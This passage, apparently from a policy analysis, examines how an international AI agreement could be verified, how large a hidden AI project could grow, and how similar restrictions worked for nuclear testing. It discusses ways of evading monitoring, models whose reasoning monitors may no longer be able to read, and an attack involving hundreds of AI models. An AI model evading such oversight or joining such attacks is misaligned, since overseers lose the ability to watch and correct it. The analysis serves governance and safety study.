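Harack, Trager and colleagues reach a similar judgement in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They consider rules about data-centre computing unverifiable today but verifiable after about five years of serious effort, perhaps sooner. Countries would have to install purpose-built monitoring hardware in data centres and analyse confidential data in a separate data centre that both sides had checked. Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification of detailed rules about AI in weapons, even after five years.

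They reached this judgement under deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that developers could train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms would improve rapidly, and that armed forces and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work that a treaty might have to cover. An agreement that faced fewer of these difficulties should be easier to verify. But the forecast depends on governments making the effort, and it is not independent confirmation of the forecast by Baker and colleagues, because Miles Brundage co-wrote both reports.

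Engineers have started to build some of the parts. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network taps with re-running on a rack of H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, operates racks of H100 servers on which a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring. That team controls the test plan and publishes both its successes and failures. Amodo is describing its own and a partner's products, so the attacking team's results will be more informative.

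These pilots are far smaller than the clusters of thousands of chips that Baker and colleagues have in mind. Cankaya wants a system that states could install within weeks or months, at less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally less than 1%. Nobody has shown that a working system can meet these goals. If an agreement came into force before the technical checks were ready, inspectors could still verify that chips were switched off, but switching them off would also stop their legal uses.

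Inspectors would therefore be more likely to miss forbidden work at declared sites now than they may be in a few years. A large training run would be hard to hide because it would have to evade taps, re-running and power sensors all at once for weeks. Small runs and forbidden uses of permitted models would be much harder to detect.

### The conflict between assurance and secrecy

Most of these checks collect information a rival would want. An article in the defence and foreign policy publication War on the Rocks considers an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare all training runs above a certain size. To confirm that a run stayed below the limit, inspectors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, what passes over the network and what the training involves. They could learn from the answers how quickly the other country can mobilise its computing power,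 which sites do national security work and how a leading laboratory organises its training.

The article draws on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is easy to see and to distinguish from other buildings. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the factory around it may contain trade secrets unrelated to weapons. AI data centres are large and visible like silos, but like fermenters they have several uses, because the same chips can serve customers, researchers and the armed forces.

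The article's central claim is that improving one part of verification can make another part worse. Better AI analysis helps inspectors recognise a forbidden training run from a small amount of data, but also helps them infer secrets from that data. A series of simple compliance reports may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if analysts combine them with satellite images, job advertisements and chip purchases. A rival could also store the reports and analyse them years later with better systems.

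If the operator discloses less to prevent this, inspectors have more doubt, which opponents of the agreement can use to demand more intrusive checks. American and Soviet leaders similarly disagreed over how many inspections a nuclear test ban required. The conflict is worse for ambitious agreements. Inspectors can learn a lot about whether a very large training run took place from chip counts and power use. But Cankaya argues that these totals reveal too little to enforce rules on which models people run and what they use them for, and therefore wants to capture every individual workload.

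The War on the Rocks article proposes "filterability" as a requirement for any monitoring system. The system should separate the answer about whether a country is complying from all other information, and the inspected country should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. A promise by inspectors to ignore the other information would not be enough.

Cankaya's design is meant to let inspectors check agreed claims without seeing confidential records. The records never leave the data centre, even in encrypted form, and inspectors receive only hashes and the agreed answers. Neither country has to trust the other's chips, because devices from different suppliers compute the same hashes and check one another's results. Sensors monitor for hidden radio or sound signals that could carry data out of the building. Amodo calls this principle structured transparency, in which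 the parties agree on a narrow set of claims to check and keep model weights and customer data private.

This would protect the content of the records much better than patterns of activity. For example, a stream of hashes may still show when a cluster is busy. Sending reports on a fixed schedule could hide some of that, but outsiders could still observe a site's electricity use and purchases. The War on the Rocks article calls it conjecture that this way of monitoring frontier computing can work against a hostile state. Cankaya presents the design as a working draft and asks security specialists to point out its mistakes.

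Privacy-preserving checks also cannot make a country want to be monitored. The article assumes that each country would rather have reliable warning of the other's progress than keep its own secret. A leading country that expected a lasting advantage from reaching powerful AI first would have little reason to accept that exchange, however well the technology protected the country's secrets.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

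People can find out things that no sensor measures, such as why a company ran an experiment and whether its staff ignored a warning. Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key step toward verifiable promises to pace AI development, and compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside large banks.

In mid-October 2026, Anthropic gave office space, company equipment and access to internal systems to six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes the access as broadly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

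METR can publish its findings without approval. Anthropic may remove only certain kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal is justified. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower levels of access. Evaluators at the middle level learn less but can still publish freely, while those at the lowest level carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

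The arrangement is voluntary, so it lacks the legal force of bank supervision. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that companies still have considerable control over what outsiders can see and investigate. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work, although the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody who does other significant business with a laboratory should evaluate it.

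An earlier METR project at Anthropic, separate from the embedded programme, shows how secrecy limits even a friendly evaluation. METR spent 11 weeks studying how fast the company was improving its models, with access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

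Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing the causes of the company's faster progress would risk giving others a roadmap for going faster. He may well be right, but that is a problem for international inspection, because a foreign evaluator with the same access as METR would learn those causes. Unlike a computer, which can delete what it has processed, a person who has spent months inside a laboratory cannot forget how its training works.

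Countries are therefore unlikely to give a rival's inspectors employee-like access in its present form. Each country could embed its own evaluators and send their findings to the other, but China would have little reason to believe American evaluators without further evidence. Inspectors from neutral countries might be more acceptable to both. Cankaya suggests that inspection teams include people of diverse backgrounds who watch one another, which would make it harder for one government to recruit a whole team. Foreign inspectors could also ask a short list of agreed questions and test the answers with re-run samples.

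Domestic evaluators could still help prepare for inspections by learning which internal records inspectors would need to detect a violation and which they could do without. IFP recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together to develop the technical capacity for verification.

### Research that needs few chips

A researcher with a promising idea may be able to test it on a handful of chips. The MIRI team says that about two-thirds of the innovations in one study used less computing power than 16 H100s, the most that its draft agreement lets anyone keep outside a monitored facility. About two-thirds also used less than 10²² FLOP, the level at which the draft starts to require approval.

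In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of MIRI listed 36 innovations used in pretraining two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he used the paper that introduced it to estimate how many operations the experiments took and how powerful the hardware was.

The table shows five of them, with the hardware converted to H100s. The last column shows how long 16 H100s at half speed would take to perform the same number of operations.

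| Innovation | Purpose | Hardware in H100-equivalents | Operations (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into units for the model | 0.02 | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 19 minutes |
| Transformer | Basic design of today's language models | 0.09 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 hours |
| RMSNorm | Keeps numbers inside the model stable | 0.15 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 5 hours |
| FlashAttention | Speeds up a central step of the transformer | 2.5 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 22 hours |
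| ZeRO | Divides training among many chips | 50 | Negligible | – |

All the published experiments behind the transformer could be run in an afternoon on the largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored. Developing ZeRO, by contrast, took many chips but hardly any operations. A quarter of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations, often because they did the same mathematics more efficiently and needed no large training run to show that they worked.

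Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Even a limit of eight H100s, or a limit on operations at the level used to train the 2019 model GPT-2, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations studied.

This conclusion depends on what the papers reported. They usually leave out failed experiments, early exploration and later tests at a larger scale, so the work took more computing than the study counts. The sample also excludes the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google, and it covers only pretraining, although reinforcement learning has since taken a much larger share of development. Some papers did not give enough information for an estimate. Because the study counts every innovation equally, half of the innovations may represent much more or much less than half of the progress.

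Caps would probably be even less effective than this, because researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to economise now. Under a cap, they could test ideas on smaller models, stop poor experiments sooner and concentrate on methods that need less computing.

However, new methods are taking more computing to develop. Among innovations that took a significant number of operations, that number grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year, while the power of the hardware used roughly doubled each year. If both trends continued to 2028, the median innovation would use about 1,000 H100s, far above the MIRI limit for unmonitored hardware. Excluding innovations with negligible operations, the median would be about 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI ceiling for training. These limits would then obstruct much more research than the historical comparison suggests, unless researchers adapted.

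### Approved methods, auditors and interviews

Chip limits cannot stop small experiments, so the MIRI draft would restrict how researchers scale up their ideas, by allowing only approved methods in medium-sized training runs. Developers would have to show inspectors their code, and the inspectors would compare it with the approved list, probably using automated tools. At first the list would include all the major known methods, so companies could continue familiar work.

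The list would make it difficult to test new ideas at scale on monitored chips. Researchers need such tests because a method that improves a small model may fail on a large one. But the list wouldn't cover experiments below 10²² FLOP or anything run on a hidden cluster. The MIRI team suggests that states could extend the list to all chip use. Inspectors would then have to examine far more ordinary work, and someone would still have to decide when a small change to an approved method makes it a new one.

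To check the research itself, the team would place auditors in organisations that used to develop frontier AI. If OpenAI switched to only building products from existing models, for example, American and Chinese auditors would need enough access to confirm that its staff were not working on more capable ones. The team's precedent is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. Those inspectors work for the plant's own government, though. Auditors from a rival country would raise the same secrecy problems as foreign embedded evaluators.

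Interviews could reveal contradictions between researchers' accounts of their work and their computing records. Baker and colleagues say better lie detection might help, but warn that governments could abuse it. Interviews and audits also require a clear rule about what people may not study. The MIRI team admits that it has not yet found a good working definition of restricted research.

The team is nevertheless cautiously optimistic because it believes that, of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at leading AI companies, only a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier development. One member's rough guess is that if the top 500 researchers stopped work, frontier algorithms would improve at about a third of their present pace. Inspectors could plausibly keep track of 500 people, but they would miss a student or engineer whom nobody had thought to include.

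### When AI systems do the research

Automated AI research weakens this plan. If a model can design and run experiments, people with less training can use it to do work that once required a leading researcher. Inspectors then have to watch more people. Each project also needs fewer staff, so there are fewer people who might refuse to take part, contradict one another in interviews or report the work.

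The effect is already visible at Anthropic. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the benchmark estimate as 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that the company had not achieved this by increasing its training compute faster. Infobae reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI use accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

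Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given a few months earlier for Mythos 5. These estimates came from informal polls, and METR considered them very weak evidence. Faster individual work also does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. But even if AI only tripled each researcher's productivity, fewer than 170 people could do the work of 500, so a watch list of critical researchers would lose much of its value.

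For now, people still direct the work. METR found that Anthropic's researchers mainly use AI as an assistant, and McCandlish summarised METR's view as that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training alone. Watching leading researchers would therefore still have constrained a project in late 2026. But METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part.

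Unlike human researchers, AI systems that do research need chips to run, so an agreement could look for automated research in the records of declared data centres. But this research runs as inference, which most agreements would permit. A sensor that distinguishes training from inference, such as the one Kimpson tested, would not show whether a model was answering a customer or inventing a better training method.

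Cankaya thinks the hardest violation to detect is the secret use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose. Inspectors would have to examine at least a random sample of the model's prompts and outputs, and checks of this kind expose the most information and are the furthest from ready. Skilled researchers could also divide a forbidden project into requests that each looked like ordinary programming.

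The time to develop these checks may be short. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, which is 15 months away. Harack and colleagues allow five years of serious effort for verifying data-centre rules, a period that would end in late 2031 if governments began now.

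## How far a hidden project could get

Even if some prohibited work escapes the inspectors, the agreement reduces risk unless that work is dangerous enough to cancel the gain. The danger depends on what a hidden project could achieve with the chips and people it has, and on how advanced legal projects are. A project that trails far behind its legal rivals under one agreement could be ahead of everyone under another.

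### How much computing could stay hidden

One member of the MIRI team guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape the checks, but admits that nobody knows. Owners might hide chips before the agreement starts. They might also buy large numbers of gaming chips and modify them, although inspectors should notice that easily.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* gives larger estimates. Its 80% confidence interval is that a Chinese effort could obtain 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute if it began diverting chips a year before the deal, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents does not account for detection.

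Figures in other accounts of the plan seem to conflict with these. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) puts the share of existing chips that inspectors could track down at 98.5%. Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99% of AI compute sits in large data centres that could be declared. One of the plan's authors gives the hidden project in the story about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of some 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029.

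These figures are mostly consistent. The 1.5% of chips that inspectors would miss is just above the estimated range of 0.1% to 1.4%, so 98.5% looks like a cautious estimate of what they would find. The median estimate is that they would miss about 0.5% and find 99.5%. If 1.5 million chips are 0.5% of the total, the world has about 300 million when the deal begins, which is plausible a year or so after it had 200 million. The 500,000 chips in the story are 0.25% of the earlier total, so the fictional project has fewer chips than the median estimate. The 99% figure describes where chips are before anyone tries to hide them.

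However, a small share of the world's chips can be a large share of one country's. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI compute as China. If that ratio still held when the deal began, China would own at most about 18 million of the 300 million H100-equivalents, and 1.5 million would be more than 8% of China's total. Astral Codex Ten writes that the United States could be confident of finding at least 98.5% of China's chips. That does not follow from finding 98.5% of the world's chips, because most of the missing ones could be in China.

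Evasion of chip export controls provides some evidence of how much hardware can be diverted in practice. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and investigative reporting alone point to nearly 300,000.

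| Estimate | H100-equivalents | World total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI team, low | 10,000 | 20 million | 0.05% |
| MIRI team, high | 500,000 | 20 million | 2.5% |
| Koopmanschap and Barten, approximate upper limit | 1 million | 20 million | 5% |
| Epoch AI, smuggled into China (median) | 660,000 | 20 million | 3.3% |
| Plan A, low | 300,000 | 300 million | 0.1% |
| Plan A, median | 1.5 million | 300 million | 0.5% |
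| Plan A, high | 4.2 million | 300 million | 1.4% |

The MIRI and Plan A ranges mostly overlap as shares of the world total. Plan A's absolute numbers are higher because it assumes the world will have about 15 times as many chips.

The smuggled share is well above the Plan A range, but smugglers only had to deceive American officials and suppliers. No foreign inspectors could search Chinese data centres, and China's government had not promised to help. Many of the smuggled chips may be in ordinary commercial buildings where treaty inspectors could count them. Still, the smuggling estimate is the only one in the table based on records of actual diversion. The MIRI and Plan A figures are judgements about a search nobody has carried out, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members had different intuitions about hidden projects.

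### What those chips could train

An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second. At 40% of that speed, a realistic rate for a large training run, 10,000 chips would need about 292 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. The same run would take 29 days on 100,000 chips and about six days on 500,000. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan has said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If so, even the low end of the MIRI guess would be enough chips to repeat a run of that size within a year.

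Better algorithms would shorten these times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, twice the rate the MIRI draft cites. The table shows how long a cluster would need to match a 10²⁶ FLOP run that used today's methods, assuming the sixfold rate continued and the hidden project could use every improvement.

| Chips | Today | After one year | After two years | After three years |
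|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 years | 16 months | 81 days | 14 days |
| 10,000 | 292 days | 49 days | 8 days | 32 hours |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 5 days | 19 hours | 3 hours |
| 500,000 | 6 days | 1 day | 4 hours | 39 minutes |

If algorithms keep becoming six times more efficient each year, then in three years 1,000 chips could do in two weeks what 10,000 chips need most of a year to do today. But that rate comes from a period when thousands of researchers competed freely and had enormous clusters to experiment on, and an agreement that restricted research would probably lower it. If efficiency only tripled each year, 10,000 chips would still need 32 days to do the same work after two years, instead of eight.

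A hidden project would benefit from only part of the progress made elsewhere. Plan A points out that a new model design spreads easily because researchers can describe it in a paper. It is much harder to pass on a huge library of training tasks, software designed around particular chips, or a method that works only at large scale.

### One training run and a research programme

These times cover a single run by people who already know how to do it. Researchers first have to find out what works. According to the MIRI team, a researcher may have dozens of promising ideas and can test them only by experiment, for instance by training many small models. Some larger runs fail. After a successful run, the model still needs reinforcement learning and testing, and any AI systems that do part of the research need chips too. In the Plan A story, AI research and development takes about half of the world's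 AI compute.

Suppose, for illustration, that the final run uses a tenth of a programme's computing. A model whose final run takes 10²⁶ FLOP then requires 10²⁷ in total. That would take 10,000 chips eight years, 100,000 chips 292 days, or 500,000 chips 58 days. The MIRI guess therefore includes projects that would need most of a decade to finish one model and others that could finish several a year.

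People usually cite DeepSeek's success as evidence that a small budget can be enough. As 80,000 Hours recounts, the company claimed to have trained a model that rivalled the best American ones for $6 million, while American companies were spending tens of millions. The $6 million covered training but not the earlier research and experiments. Chinese companies trail by about six and a half months with a sixteenth of America's compute, so a follower doesn't need to match the leader's hardware. But these companies could learn from American models, recruit openly and buy more chips each year. A hidden project could still learn from published work, but it would have to recruit in secret and might never get another large delivery of chips.

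### Why Plan A allows more than a decade

Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's calculation that a hidden project would need somewhat more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage. The branch of the story about a covert Chinese project implies superintelligence in about 2044. One reader was baffled that a hidden project would take so long, since the deal takes effect only about a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived, and Plan A makes nearly all new algorithms public.

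The author who replied said the main reason was compute. About 100 million of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents were used for AI research and development, while the hidden project had 500,000.

A rough calculation gives a similar answer. On the AI Futures Project's figures, each tenfold cut in research compute makes progress about six times slower, so a project with a thirtieth of the leading companies' earlier compute would progress about 14 times more slowly:

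**6^(log₁₀ 30) = 6^1.48 ≈ 14**

One year of work then takes 14 years, so a project that starts in 2030 would finish in 2044. If a tenfold cut slows work by 3.5 to 8 times, the group's likely range, the project would take between 6 and 22 years. At six years, it would finish in 2036, well before the plan's own date for superintelligence. A project three times as large would also need only about six years on the central figure.

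The calculation shows that the estimate of more than a decade follows from the group's assumptions, but not that those assumptions are correct. It also leaves out shortcuts. If the project stole the weights of a recent model, it would start much further ahead, and published algorithms would save it some of the experiments.

One of the plan's authors finds hidden projects much more worrying if the deal begins after AI has automated the writing of software for AI research. He thinks the prospects are very good if it begins a year before that point, and better still if it begins sooner. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had been a year earlier, which suggests that the time for an early start may be running out.

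### A moving frontier and a frozen one

Under a slow agreement, the legal companies keep advancing. Plan A lets the world's compute grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033. If the leading companies kept their share of it and the hidden project obtained no new chips, the project's compute would fall from a thirtieth of theirs to a three-thousandth. Better algorithms would not close the gap, because the plan makes them available to everyone. Rodriguez and Cox summarise the claim that follows from this reasoning, which is that a project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the transparent ones.

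A full halt removes that protection, because legal AI development stops while the hidden project keeps improving its methods. One Plan A author imagines a hidden project with 100,000 chips in 2040, after governments have dismantled the chip industry and talks on how to restart AI development safely have dragged on for years. By then the project has made its algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient and is a few years from fully automating AI research. The author thinks 100,000 chips would give the project little strategic advantage under Plan A but might give it more under a halt. He does not consider the comparison obvious either way.

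Amodei has warned against slowing down by more than the lead over China. The same reasoning applies to a secret project, since a halt is safe only until the project catches up.

This argument for a slow agreement assumes that a project is less dangerous if it is behind. That is reasonable if the danger is one country dominating the others, since rivals with stronger AI could defend themselves, but less convincing if the danger is an AI that escapes human control. A hidden project that reaches superintelligence in 2040 might cause a catastrophe even if legal companies reached it in 2038, unless the companies' systems could detect or contain the hidden project's AI. Someone who shares MIRI's fear that a single superintelligence could kill everyone will care mainly about when the hidden project reaches superintelligence, and much less about whether others get there first.

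Plan A also includes a pause. Astral Codex Ten describes it as taking place in the mid-2030s, when AI has reached about the level of top human geniuses, with those systems working on alignment during the pause. A hidden project would then be trying to catch up with a fixed level of capability, though a much more advanced one than if governments halted development today. Plan A responds that by 2040 better lie detectors and privacy-preserving monitoring would make it possible to be very confident that no hidden project existed. It also says, with less confidence, that inspectors would very likely find a project of that size without such tools. Neither tool exists yet in the form the plan requires.

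### Replies from supporters of a halt

Supporters of a halt point out that hidden chips wear out. One argues that most would break after about five years of use, which would badly hurt a project that couldn't replace them. The MIRI team also expects the number of unmonitored chips to fall, but knows of no good estimate of how fast.

Whether chip wear matters depends on how quickly the project's algorithms improve. The next table assumes that the project starts with a thirtieth of the computing power used to reach the frozen frontier and catches up once better algorithms make up the difference. The last column also assumes that a fifth of the remaining chips fail each year, leaving about a third after five years.

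| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time to catch up if no chips fail | Time to catch up if a fifth fail each year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 1.9 years | 2.2 years |
| 3 times | 3.1 years | 3.9 years |
| 1.5 times | 8.4 years | 19 years |
| 1.2 times | 19 years | Never |

At recent rates of progress, hardware wear would hardly limit a hidden project. It would be decisive only if the project improved its methods very slowly. That could well happen, since the project would have few researchers and few chips for experiments, and a halt would cut off most of the published research it could borrow. Whether wear limits the project therefore depends on how well the agreement restricts research, which is much harder for inspectors to monitor than hardware. The table is simplified. It treats ability as hardware multiplied by efficiency and ignores any breakthrough that would let a small project jump ahead.

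The MIRI team relies on enforcement as well. In its view, leaders who believed that superintelligence would probably kill everyone would spend billions on better verification and demand more intrusive inspections if the first ones left doubt. They would threaten to destroy the AI infrastructure of a country that refused. Some supporters go further and argue that nobody could doubt the great powers were serious after they had dismantled their own chip factories. One supporter guesses that spies would have a more than 70% chance of uncovering a hidden project in such a world, and expects bombing to follow.

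One objection is that even frightened governments would be tempted to cheat, because each could gain power by building an AI slightly more capable than the treaty allows. On this view, fear leads governments to agree on a lower limit but does not remove the temptation to exceed it. Supporters reply that countries sometimes keep promises even when they would gain by cheating. The MIRI team assumes that leaders share its beliefs about extinction. A government that thought the danger exaggerated would be more tempted to cheat, and its rivals could not easily tell whether it took the danger seriously.

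A halt might also leave a hidden AI with less to exploit. Under Plan A, the owners of a secretly built superior model could connect it to existing robot factories, drone armies and huge data centres. In a world without advanced chips or many robots, they would first have to build these things, and other countries would probably notice. This is a good reason to doubt that a hidden project could win through industrial or military growth. It is less reassuring if a superintelligence could do great harm from a small hidden site, for example by designing a weapon that needed no factories.

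### Whether hidden work is more dangerous

Nobody has measured the danger of a unit of hidden work, the quantity b in the formula for total risk. It depends on the chance that the work produces a dangerous model and the chance that such a model then causes a disaster. Less compute and fewer staff lower the first chance, while the lack of outside checks probably raises the second. As an illustration, if a unit of hidden work were a tenth as likely as a unit of open work to produce a dangerous model, but that model were five times as likely to cause a disaster, the hidden work would be half as dangerous. If hidden work were just as likely as open work to produce such a model, it would be five times as dangerous. The danger therefore depends heavily on how far the hidden project lags behind open work.

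The attack on Hugging Face, in which more than 700 OpenAI models took part, is some evidence that outsiders can catch dangerous behaviour that a company misses. Galetti (2026), in *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation*, writes that Hugging Face discovered the attack and OpenAI did not. The article is an opinion column, and one incident can't show how often companies miss such behaviour. But the same attack could have gone worse if it had come from a secret site, because the victim would have had more trouble identifying the source and the project's managers would have had strong reason to deny responsibility.

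The same secrecy could also encourage some precautions. An attack on an outside company might expose the whole project, so its managers would want to isolate their computers more strictly than a commercial developer does. A hidden project also can't release its model to millions of customers, so ordinary criminals can't misuse it through a public service.

But scarce computing also gives developers a motive to choose efficient methods, even if people can no longer follow the model's reasoning. Galetti cites a July 2025 warning from 41 researchers that a change in model design could leave developers unable to monitor reasoning written out in text. Astral Codex Ten expects legal companies under Plan A to keep that reasoning readable, because they would no longer be racing. The plan would also have AIs from other companies and countries watch their models, and human monitors would examine anything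 suspicious. A secret project would still face competition and would lack the extra monitors.

A shortage of skilled people would slow the project and leave fewer of them to work on safety. One critic of the MIRI draft worries that drug cartels could overcome the shortage, since they have money and experience with illegal technology, and a ban would leave researchers without legal work and chips without legal uses. The MIRI team answers that few people know how to do frontier development and that colleagues and governments would press them hard not to defect. Existing chips would also keep much of their legal value, because the draft lets owners run today's models under monitoring. This reply is fairly strong while human experts remain essential, but it would weaken if a cartel could use its own chips to run AI systems that do the research.

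### A supervised shadow project

Under a long halt, governments would know less and less about what a hidden project might have achieved. The international authorities could respond by running a "shadow" project under close supervision, using only as many chips as they thought a hidden project could have. Its progress would give them an idea of how far a hidden project might have got.

The MIRI team member who discusses the proposal is undecided about it. Sometimes he worries that the authorities would be building what the agreement was meant to prevent, just to learn about a project that might not exist. At other times he compares it to penetration testing, in which a company hires people to break into its own systems. He also notes that if international supervision could make developing superintelligence safe, a halt would be unnecessary, and governments could let companies continue under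 worldwide safety rules. He thinks supervision would still leave a substantial risk of losing control.

The authorities would have trouble choosing the test project's size. A project with 10,000 chips might badly underestimate what a hidden project with 500,000 could achieve, but a test at that larger size could become the most capable AI project in the world, and its methods would be worth stealing. A smaller project could study how fast algorithms improve without training a large model, although it would miss methods that work only at scale. Under a slow agreement, there is much less need for a test project because companies developing AI legally are already showing what more compute and better algorithms can do.

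## What earlier restrictions pushed out of sight

When governments have restricted dangerous technologies, some of the restricted work has usually continued. Countries moved nuclear tests underground after a treaty restricted testing, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme despite a treaty against such weapons. Iraq tried to enrich uranium next to the buildings that inspectors visited, and smugglers have supplied China with American AI chips. These cases differ in what moved, how much of it outsiders could see, and whether the harm still decreased.

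### The 1963 ban on nuclear tests

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. The main obstacle was underground testing, because instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Americans therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. According to a chronology in TIME, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year in August 1960, when the United States was suggesting 20. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, but the talks continued. By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven inspections, and the Soviets said they might accept two or three.

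A misunderstanding about the number of inspections made the gap harder to close. The US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* describes two informal conversations in late 1962 between the American negotiator Arthur Dean and a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. The Soviets believed afterward that Washington would accept two to four inspections, and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy agreeing to that number. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten.

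As War on the Rocks points out, the Soviet figure of three inspections and the American figure of seven were political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept. Neither side had calculated how many inspections it would take to catch a violation. Khrushchev regarded more than three visits as spying. Scientists from both countries proposed automatic seismic stations as a less intrusive method, but Kennedy's science adviser warned that too little was known about Soviet earthquakes for the stations to replace inspectors. The two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, so compromising on five inspections might not have produced a deal.

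On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on that day's meeting. The American and British negotiators saw no point in arguing and offered to ban tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, without any inspections. The three countries initialled a treaty on those terms ten days later. It left out underground tests because a ban on those would have required inspectors.

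The three countries then did all their testing underground. The table uses annual counts from Fedchenko's *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017*, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The atmospheric column includes a few underwater tests.

| Country | Atmospheric, to 1963 | Underground, to 1963 | Atmospheric, from 1964 | Underground, from 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 217 | 132 | 0 | 683 |
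| Soviet Union | 219 | 2 | 0 | 494 |
| Britain | 21 | 2 | 0 | 22 |
| France | 4 | 5 | 46 | 155 |
| China | 0 | 0 | 23 | 22 |

The treaty did not cause all 1,199 of the underground tests that its three original parties conducted from 1964. The United States was already moving its tests underground, with 57 in 1962, 43 in 1963 and 45 in 1964. The Soviet Union changed much more sharply, having tested underground only twice before the treaty. But it had conducted 78 atmospheric tests in 1962, and after the treaty it never conducted more than 31 underground tests in a year. The treaty may therefore have reduced Soviet testing as well as moving it underground, although 1962 is a poor baseline because it was an exceptionally busy year.

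American officials had planned for testing to move underground. In August 1963, the month the three governments signed the treaty, the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission began preparing a series of more powerful underground tests. The military chiefs told the administration that they had no major problems with the treaty.

Fallout nevertheless fell a great deal. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation (UNSCEAR) estimates in *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation* (2000) that the world's average annual dose from atmospheric tests peaked at 0.11 millisieverts in 1963 and had dropped below 0.006 by the 1990s, a fall of about 95%. For comparison, natural sources give the average person about 2.4 millisieverts a year. Underground tests released radioactive material only occasionally, though 32 of those in Nevada contaminated land outside the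 test site. Underground tests were also less powerful on average, and UNSCEAR puts their combined yield at about 90 megatonnes, compared with 440 for atmospheric tests.

Not all of the fall can be attributed to the treaty, because the three governments had already stopped testing once without one and might have done so again. France and China did not join, and they carried out 69 atmospheric tests between them, the last in 1980. Even so, moving a test underground removed almost all of its fallout. In the formula for total risk, b was close to zero for fallout, so a high leakage rate did little damage. For the arms race, b was much closer to a, because engineers could keep developing new warheads through underground tests.

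The displaced tests were also legal and fairly easy to notice, and detection has since improved. When North Korea tested a bomb underground in September 2017, seismic stations around the world located the explosion. But estimates of its power ranged from 50 kilotonnes to one megatonne, and the international monitoring network found no radioactive material it could clearly link to the test. Fedchenko notes that seismic data alone cannot strictly prove that an explosion was nuclear.

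### The Soviet biological weapons programme

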